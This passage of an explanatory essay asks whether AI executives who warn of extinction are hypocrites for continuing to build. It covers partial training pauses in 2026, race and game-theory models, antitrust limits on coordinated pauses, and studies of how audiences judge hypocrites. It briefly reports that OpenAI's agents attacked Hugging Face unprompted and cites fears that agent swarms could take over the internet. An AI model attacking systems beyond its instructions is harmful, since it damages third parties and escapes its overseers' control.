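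A precautionary stop has happened only in part. When Astra approached the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI stopped some of its work, which is more than any lab had done before at a threshold of its own. But it didn't stop all development of the model, and it began rewriting the framework in the same month. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities outpaced safety. OpenAI can argue that its new security measures were the safeguards the framework required, and that it could fairly continue once they were in place. Outsiders could not independently confirm this before Astra's launch. The hold on the largest run is the best example of caution, because OpenAI gave up time on a model that had not yet done anything.

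AI companies had not coordinated a slowdown by December 2026. In August the technology writer M. G. Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver must slow down, but noted that the labs had no formal agreement to do so. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rival labs, Siddiqui reported. By then Amodei and many AI company employees had publicly asked for the means to slow down together. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training in the same few weeks, but each chose its own terms and neither could check the other's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

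Critics can still accurately say that nobody has carried out the coordinated pause the pause letter asked for. But at least one lab paused in the summer of 2026, so the broader claim that no lab ever paused is now false.

### Releases that governments and companies held back

Governments have also suspended the use of AI models that had already been trained. Nine days after the date on the pause letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after making privacy changes. In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models. Neither order was a lab's decision to stop training, so neither is evidence for or against the charge of hypocrisy.

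Companies have delayed releases by choice more often than they have stopped training. TIME reported that Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. ChatGPT came out that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI twice delayed a model it planned to let anyone download, the second time for extra safety tests, and released it in August. Anthropic said it had been "deliberately more conservative" when it released a safer version of Mythos in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

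Anthropic went further with a stronger model, called only Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had no plans to sell the model but was using it "heavily" for coding and generating data. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) suggested in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model might be too dangerous to release, might help competitors catch up, or might simply be specialised for internal work. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

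Keeping such a model private protects the public from customers who would misuse it. It does not slow AI development and may speed it up, because Anthropic's researchers have a better assistant than anyone else can buy.

### Money and staff for safety

The companies do not routinely publish what they spend on safety research, so figures are scattered. In July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to a new team that would work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received anything close to this share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it.

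In October 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft announced a fund for outside safety research. The companies and charitable donors together contributed a little over $10 million, about a tenth of the minimum cost of training GPT-4.

The sums in 2026 were larger, although much of the money went on security. OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring cost is a continuing expense that grows with the amount of computing the company monitors. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic later acknowledged that this effort had overlooked the tests that outside organisations ran on its models, where the July incidents took place.

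## Whether one company could have stopped alone

AI executives who say their technology might kill everyone usually justify building it by arguing that if their company stopped, a less careful one would take its place and the danger would be at least as great. If this replacement argument is sound, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could fully believe the extinction statement and still have good reason to keep building. But the argument also serves their interests, so each step needs evidence.

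### The steps of the argument

The replacement argument has four premises:

1. If one careful company stops, its rivals will carry on.
2. The rivals will soon build whatever that company would have built.
3. The rivals are less careful.
4. A careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer, and would lose that influence by stopping.

If all four are true, a unilateral pause leaves people no safer and may leave them in more danger.

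If one company stopped, its rivals would probably carry on. The labs rejected the pause letter in 2023. In August 2026, soon after Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, Alphabet's chief executive promised to accelerate.

How quickly competitors would catch up with a company that paused has changed. When the pause letter appeared, no other company had released a model as good as GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic took roughly a year to match it. OpenAI could therefore have delayed the frontier by several months on its own. By 2026 the leading labs were much closer together. Amodei thinks the time would have been wasted in 2023. He wrote in his September essay that studying the models of that period was like trying to understand human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". If he is right, a pause by one company would have caused the longest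 delay at a time when researchers could make little use of it.

The claim that rivals are less careful cannot be true for every lab that makes it, because one of them must be the least careful. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a researcher in antitrust law, notes that each lab might consider itself the careful one and conclude that it should keep going. Anthropic can reasonably say that xAI is less careful, given xAI's record, but OpenAI would have more trouble saying the same about Anthropic.

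### Two labs, two choices

Game theory shows how much depends on what the executives believe. In this invented example, two labs each choose whether to stop or race. The numbers show how much each lab values the result, counting only money and prestige.

| | Lab B stops | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

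A does better by racing whether B stops (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used for the labs' position in July 2026. A promise to stop is worth little here, because each lab gains by breaking it.

But that table leaves out extinction. Suppose both labs think that racing brings a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and count that outcome as a loss of 100. The expected loss is 2 percent of 100, so both labs' scores fall by 2 whenever either lab races, since a catastrophe would also kill the people at a lab that had stopped.

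| | Lab B stops | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A should still race if B races, because −1 is better than −2, but it should now stop if B stops, because 3 is better than 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each lab would stop if it were sure the other would. With these numbers, a lab should stop whenever it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to stop.

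An executive who believes the extinction statement should see his situation as an assurance game, because a chance of extinction slightly above 1 percent is enough to change the payoffs to those of that game. He can then keep building and publicly ask for an agreement without contradicting himself.

The executives have said much the same. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". When Hassabis was asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so.

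These statements are easy to make, however. An executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also like his rivals to stop, and might call for a pause that he intended to cheat on. A better test is whether he will let outsiders check what his company does, because checks would be a nuisance to an honest lab but would ruin a plan to cheat.

The second table also assumes that one lab racing is as dangerous as two. Suppose instead that the chance of extinction is 4 percent if two labs race and 2 percent if only one does. When both race, each gets −3. Lab A would get −2 by stopping, so it should stop even if Lab B keeps racing. With these numbers, the replacement argument fails if removing one competitor lowers the risk by more than one percentage point.

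### How rivalry lowers caution

In *Racing to the Precipice*, written in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave a reason to think that an extra competitor adds danger. They modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins.

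The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe.

When two teams know each other's capability, the most precaution the leader can take without being overtaken equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more, the second team would accept the extra danger of cutting its own precautions in order to overtake it. The table shows what happens when the leader is ahead by 0.2.

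| Enmity | Leader's precaution | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that the race has one winner and that safety work only slows a team down, whereas some safety work makes an AI system more useful to customers. But the model does show that a leader's caution depends on its rivals as well as its own intentions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so can better information about everyone's capabilities, because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety work it must skip to catch up.

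The founders of these companies have shown plenty of enmity, as when Altman told Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first.

### The careful company that adds a competitor

The industry's history complicates the replacement argument. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each set out to offer a better alternative to existing labs. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, as Notebookcheck notes. Each time, people who worried about a race added another competitor to it, which gave the other companies one more reason not to stop.

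In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. That would have reduced the number of competing companies without requiring anyone to give up on building AGI. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it was still competing with Anthropic in December 2026.

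A company that stopped might also persuade others to follow. Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" relies on similar influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice (Amodei, 2026). He adds in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If rivals copy Anthropic's restraint so readily, it is harder to argue that they would ignore a halt.

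Amodei could reply that a safety practice costs a rival little, while a halt might cost it billions of dollars. The distinction is fair, but it suggests that the race to the top works best for the least important measures. A halt by the leading company might influence governments more than rivals, since a minister could hardly call the danger a sales pitch if a company had shut down its most valuable project over it. Nobody has tried this, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short and partial to show what a long one would achieve.

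A moral objection is that if every lab can excuse itself by saying the others would continue anyway, no lab is to blame for the race they are all running. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but can get a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George was specially responsible for what he did himself, whatever others would do in his place. George would at least be filling an existing job, whereas Amodei and Musk created new labs, so they cannot say that the same work would have gone on there without them.

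This objection means that an executive who relies on the replacement argument has a duty to look for a way out of the race, because the argument justifies racing only while no agreement is available. The objection does not prove that stopping would have made anyone safer.

### What the executives did to get an agreement

For most of 2023 to 2025 the executives did little in public to arrange a joint halt. That changed in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's June essay set out the conditions for a credible pause, which Felstead summarises. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes. In July Hassabis proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown.

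On 28 July employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement organised by two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing that work, but does not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that many signers "don't want a pause" but were looking for the option of one.

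Amodei signed the statement. The prominent names at the top of the list of signatories, as copied that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta but not Altman, Hassabis or Musk. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

By one count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers included 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz thought the wording went about as far as it could without losing important signers, but Nate Soares thought it was too soft. Soares replied to the statement's opening, which says a better future is "not guaranteed", that if engineers disagreed this badly about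 whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every lab should behave as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

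Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only one of them without waiting for its rivals:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each lab gives outsiders, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its promises and report incidents. Anthropic adopted this step alone.
- **Coordination among democracies:** companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
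- **Global coordination:** the United States and its allies seek terms with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Using the evaluators is the most useful step for escaping an assurance game, because they could tell each lab whether the others were keeping their word. Karpf doubts they would be independent enough, but without a check of this kind, no lab could safely rely on another's promise.

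Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded within hours. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to Wheatley. Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The four men agreed on much more than they committed to, since only Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit evaluators that weekend.

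In November Amodei published a second essay outlining a federal law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and would pace frontier AI development more generally. States could mostly set stricter rules, and obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits, according to the passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The proposal was a clear improvement on the draft bill that had embarrassed Anthropic a month earlier.

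By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei said it had also taken first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily, which it hoped to formalise over time. But he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. In terms of the tables, he wants both labs to slow down rather than stop.

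Mowshowitz objected that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, Anthropic encourages its rivals to join both races. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but "accelerates the field". He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

### Washington's refusal

The executives were asking for help from a government that wanted them to go faster. In August David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices that issue driving licences. He argued it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", Fortune (2026) reported.

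Trump gave the same answer the day after Amodei's September essay. At a golf tournament in Ireland, he said that America was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted there could be some guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Congress was divided and had not acted.

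The worry about China is the replacement argument applied to countries, and Amodei shares some of it. *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* quotes him as once saying it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both countries would slow down. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a lead allows a team to be careful. If America is as far ahead as Trump says, it has room for some delay. Amodei makes a similar case, and would protect the lead with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips.

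The administration was open to some cooperation. When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by each company's board, but leaves the companies to police themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord gave a lab no assurance that its rivals would slow down.

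### The antitrust problem

Even willing companies might break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of an agreement between competitors, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including many agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, a promise by competitors to stop developing products.

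Safety may not be much of a defence. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the purpose of the law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk to people outside the industry. But he thinks a company's lawyers might still reasonably advise against joining, given the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

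The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a lab should pause work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notify other labs, which would pause work on similar models until researchers had dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause. A formal agreement is much riskier, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The terms that would make a pause dependable, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

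Amodei therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Both men have a point, because a lab can admit evaluators or report its accidents without limiting anyone's output, but an agreement to limit the speed of development is much closer to what the law forbids. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

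Felstead does not want a general exemption either. He favours clearer guidance from regulators and a narrow mechanism for safety agreements. He thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require labs to stop at specified capability levels, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. An earlier article in Lawfare warned that even the perception of legal risk can deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety.

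On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, Huamani reported. They relied mainly on the executives' public replies to Amodei, but also cited the July statement's remark about competitive pressure. According to Felstead, the plaintiffs would need to show an actual agreement. Public posts that praise an essay but settle no terms look like weak evidence of an agreement.

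Within ten days, Coxon had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of moving recklessly fast, and subscribers had accused them of conspiring to move too slowly. The two complaints conflict less than they seem to, because the subscribers say they don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

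## Whether the conduct contradicts the words, and what follows if it does

An executive may have had good reason to keep building if a less careful rival would otherwise have taken his place. He could still be a hypocrite, because hypocrisy depends on how his conduct fits with what he told the public. Critics use the word for several different faults, and signing the extinction statement exposes an executive to different charges than signing the pause letter. Even if critics prove that he was a hypocrite, his warning about AI may still be true.

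### Three faults with one name

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone a hypocrite. Shea writes in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced* that the usual accusations include deceit, a lack of seriousness about morality, a mismatch between judgement and action, and disregard for other people's equal standing.

The clearest kind of hypocrisy is pretending to hold a belief. A politician who praises a religion he privately despises is a hypocrite even if he never breaks its rules. First Things' *What's So Bad About Hypocrisy?* treats this pretense as essential to hypocrisy and points out that people who break their own moral code may still believe in it.

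Failing to live up to a sincere belief is more forgivable and may not be hypocrisy at all. Isserow and Klein note that most people are occasionally inconsistent because they change their minds or give in to temptation. On their account, a hypocrite is someone who has undermined his own claim to moral authority, which he can do in several ways. A doctor who smokes and tells her patients how hard she finds it to quit has probably not lost that authority, but one who hides her cigarettes and scolds her patients for smoking might have.

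A third fault is blaming others for what one does oneself. *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, by Fritz and Miller, gives the example of Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on a law school entrance exam. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks, "Who are you to blame me?" She is denying that Jeff has the standing, or right, to blame her, not that she cheated.

R. Jay Wallace explained in 2010 what is wrong with Jeff's reproach. Everyone has an interest in avoiding moral criticism, and Jeff protects himself from it while exposing Kate, as if her interests counted for less than his. Fritz and Miller agree that the problem is one of equality, but they think Wallace's explanation misses blame that people keep to themselves, which does not expose anyone to criticism. In their own definition, a person is a hypocrite about a moral rule if he meets two conditions:

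1. He is blameworthy for breaking the rule.
2. He is disposed to blame others for breaking it but not himself, and has no justifiable reason for the difference.

They argue that people have a right to blame one another because they are moral equals. A hypocrite rejects that equality when he exempts himself from blame, so he gives up the right. If Jeff blamed himself as readily as he blamed Kate, he would keep his standing to blame her.

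The philosopher Macalester Bell objects that people also blame others in petty, mean and arrogant ways, and nobody thinks they lose their standing to blame. Fritz and Miller answer that a hypocrite, unlike these people, rejects the equality on which the right to blame rests. An arrogant person also seems to put himself above others, so this answer may not fully meet the objection. But neither side thinks that Jeff's hypocrisy makes Kate innocent.

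### What each text asked of its signers

The extinction statement says that reducing the risk "should be a global priority". It neither calls for anyone to stop building AI nor blames anyone for building it, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not condemn others for doing what they do themselves by signing it. They would have been pretending to believe in the danger if they thought it was imaginary, but Altman's 2015 posts make that unlikely in his case, and nothing strongly suggests it in the other two. The remaining accusation is that they failed to live up to what they signed.

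The pause letter is much more demanding. It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and criticized their "out-of-control race". Musk probably meant what he signed about the danger, but he misrepresented his own position by not disclosing that he had founded an AI company.

Whether Musk also blamed others for what he was doing depends on which rule he is held to. The letter he signed asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and he kept to that, because xAI's first models were weaker. But the letter also complained about the AI race, which supports a broader rule against taking part in it, and he was already breaking that rule when he signed.

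Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is a clearer example of unequal blame. He accused the company of abandoning its duty to the public while xAI was giving up its own status as a benefit corporation. He could reply that OpenAI had raised money as a charity and xAI never had, which is the kind of justifiable difference that Fritz and Miller allow. That difference explains why he might blame OpenAI more than xAI, but not why he should excuse xAI altogether.

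Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026 raises a similar problem, because he asked every frontier lab to restrain itself while his own was among the leaders. But he included Anthropic in the request, so he applied the same standard to himself as to his rivals. He did not exactly blame himself, since he thinks Anthropic is right to stay near the front. If he is wrong about that, his rivals may fairly question his standing, but they could not use his conduct to excuse their own, just as Kate could not use Jeff's.

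### Making a risk a priority and adding to it

Critics can reply that someone who calls reducing a risk a priority should at least not increase it. The extinction statement's comparison with pandemics supports this reply. If the head of a laboratory that makes viruses more contagious signed a statement calling for preventing pandemics to be a global priority, few people would accept the defense that the statement did not forbid his experiments. He would have to show that the experiments made a pandemic less likely or less deadly, perhaps by helping other scientists develop vaccines.

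The comparison with nuclear war is more favorable to the executives. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1968 to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but both kept building warheads. Each could say that its own arsenal was preventing a war. Some people found this hypocritical and others prudent, but their underlying disagreement was about whether the weapons made war less likely.

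The critics' reply is good, but it makes the charge depend on whether a company's work adds to the total danger. An executive who honestly but wrongly believes that his company reduces the danger is mistaken rather than hypocritical. To call him a hypocrite, a critic needs evidence that he knew he was adding to the danger, or that he did not treat the danger as a priority even by his own standards.

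The best evidence of this kind is that OpenAI reportedly broke its promise of computing power for safety research, which it had made weeks after Altman signed the statement. Calling something a priority means saying that money and effort should go to it first. If the reports are right, OpenAI didn't provide what it had itself decided the priority required, and this counts against Altman even if building GPT-5 made nobody less safe.

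### Whether the warning could still be true

Cigarettes cause cancer even if the doctor who says so smokes. People who reject a claim because of who makes it commit the ad hominem fallacy, and "you do it too" is one of its most common forms. Arguing that AI cannot be very dangerous because Altman is building it would be an example.

A speaker's character matters more when people believe a claim only because they trust the speaker. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, that was evidence of danger whatever anyone thought of Altman. But an executive's remark that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is mostly testimony, because listeners cannot check the calculation and have to rely on his judgement and honesty. They can reasonably give it less weight if he profits from being believed or has misled them before. *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s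 policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) cites the argument theorist Douglas Walton for the view that personal attacks can sometimes help by drawing attention to an advocate's bias.

Conduct can also be evidence of what a speaker believes. A man who says his house is about to collapse but keeps his children in it probably does not expect it to fall. The inference is weaker for an AI executive, because leaving the industry would not save him if AI killed everyone. He may keep building because he thinks stopping would not help, rather than because he thinks the danger is small.

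Self-interest is also a reason to doubt executives who call the fears overblown. Jensen Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, and Mark Zuckerberg sells advertising and AI products, so their reassurances deserve the same suspicion as Altman's warnings.

The case for taking the danger seriously never depended on the word of three chief executives. Readers who distrust all of them can look at the other people who signed the extinction statement. On the day of its release, the signers included more than 100 professors of AI. Hinton had given up his job at Google, and Bengio had no AI company to promote. These signers could still be wrong, because knowing how neural networks learn does not make anyone an expert on human extinction, and a professor may also want funding or attention.

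The accusation of hypocrisy can still be useful as a question. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* argues that a dispute over someone's standing to blame is valuable for what it reveals about the alleged wrong. When a critic asks Amodei why he builds what he fears, he has to explain why he thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would fail, and others can then test his explanation.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

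Audiences do not always judge a statement separately from the person who makes it. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand, reports five online experiments on what people hold against hypocrites. The researchers suspected that listeners take condemnation of a bad act as a signal that the speaker does not do it himself, and feel cheated when they learn that he does.

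*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a first experiment in which 619 participants each read four stories about possible wrongdoing, including one about an athlete who took performance-enhancing drugs and one about a student who cheated on a take-home chemistry exam. The researchers varied whether the main character condemned the behaviour and whether readers learned how that character behaved. Condemnation improved readers' opinion of the character only when they had no information about the character's own conduct. In the second experiment, characters improved their reputations more by condemning an act than by saying they did not do it.

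The third experiment compared two people who illegally downloaded music. Participants thought less of the one who condemned downloading than of the one who falsely denied doing it. The fourth added "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the last experiment, hypocrites who instead admitted to something unrelated but equally bad were judged no less harshly for it.

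These results suggest that people should judge Musk more harshly than the other three. Readers of the pause letter could easily have assumed that he was not about to compete with the labs he wanted to stop. Readers of the extinction statement knew that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran AI companies, so these three resemble the honest hypocrites. They may still have sent a subtler false signal if readers took their signatures to mean that their companies were putting safety first.

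*On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies, with 3,545 participants, of how listeners judge people who say that lying is sometimes acceptable and behave accordingly. Listeners penalised these people, and could penalise them more than hypocrites. An executive who says that AI is terribly dangerous but that it is right for his company to build it is taking a similarly flexible position, so he may make a poor impression even if he is honest about his conduct.

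Both sets of experiments concerned ordinary people and everyday wrongs such as lying and cheating. Almost everyone agrees that these are wrong, but many people do not think that building AI is. The stories were also short and the characters fictional, while people who judge Musk or Altman already have opinions about these men's politics and wealth.

### The climate scientist with a large house

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber studied a closer parallel, the expert who warns of a danger and adds to it. Their first two online surveys had about 3,000 American participants, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Participants read about a leading climate researcher who advised an audience to fly less and use less energy at home. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the speaker's own habits. In one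 version, an audience member asked whether he had flown across the country to give the talk, and he replied that flying was part of his job.

High energy use at home hurt the speaker's credibility more than flying did, perhaps because people excuse travel for work. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, a researcher with a modest home scored 0.55 on average and one with a large, wasteful home scored 0.00. Credibility fell among people who cared about climate change and among those who did not. Buying carbon offsets, which pay for emissions reductions elsewhere, restored only part of the lost credibility.

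In 2017 Attari and colleagues repeated the test with 3,646 people and added a policy proposal to the talk, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. The researcher's average credibility was 0.51 when his energy use was low and 0.07 when it was high. Support for the proposals also fell, but by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the drop for renewable energy was not statistically significant. Hypocrisy therefore reduced the researcher's credibility by 22 percent of the scale's range, but reduced support for his proposals by only about 5 percent of theirs.

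A separate survey of 1,772 people tested whether a speaker could regain credibility. Some participants learned that the researcher used to fly all over the world but now gave most of his talks by video, or that he used to waste energy at home but had cut back. Even a partial reform restored his credibility to about the level of someone who had always used little energy.

Pausing might help AI executives win back trust. In an August 2026 survey by Just Capital (2026), 55 percent of Americans said that a pause would increase their trust in AI models. But they were predicting their own feelings, and a pause of a week or two to repair a fault might impress them less than the one they imagined.

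Other differences limit how far the climate results apply. The researcher was asking his listeners to make a sacrifice he had avoided himself, while the signatories of the extinction statement asked nothing of ordinary readers. His house made no measurable difference to the climate, but an AI company may add much to the danger its head describes, so the executive's inconsistency could seem worse. Building AI is also an executive's job, and people might excuse it as they excused the flying.

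Audiences may also trust AI less to begin with. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. The climate participants were also more liberal than the country as a whole, and they reported only what they intended to do, with no check on whether they later turned down the heating.

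### Trust in the executives and belief in the danger

In a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 33 percent of American adults had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest figure for any group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical of how businesses use it. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), people associated AI companies most positively with access to information and scientific research, not with their leaders' credibility.

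In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab gave more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 a list of nine executives and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). Hassabis was not on the list. The table combines some of the scores in TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) with what each man has said about the danger.

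| Executive | Trust him | Position on extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 35% | Said he was not worried about AGI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 31% | Signed the extinction statement |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 30% | Signed the pause letter |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 29% | Dismisses talk of doom |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 26% | Has mentioned loss of control |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 24% | Signed the extinction statement and warns often |

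Young people don't seem to have been punishing hypocrisy in particular, because the men who warn and build did not score clearly worse than those who only build. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg scored too close together for a sample of this size to separate them, although Musk signed a call for a pause and Zuckerberg never gave a similar warning. Amodei's low score could be a penalty for his warnings, but many respondents may not have known who he was.

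Even Altman is unfamiliar to much of the public, and people who have never heard of him cannot be holding his signature against him. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31 percent of 2,000 adults did not know him that April, while 28 percent viewed him unfavourably and 18 percent favourably. Zuckerberg is better known, with only 18 percent having no opinion of him in a poll that the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published in January.

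Many Americans worry about AI even though they distrust the executives. In December 2025 YouGov found that 77 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. If that figure and Pew's are both roughly right, at least 44 percent are concerned about the threat and do not have confidence in technology leaders. Being concerned that AI could threaten humanity is, however, a weaker belief than expecting extinction.

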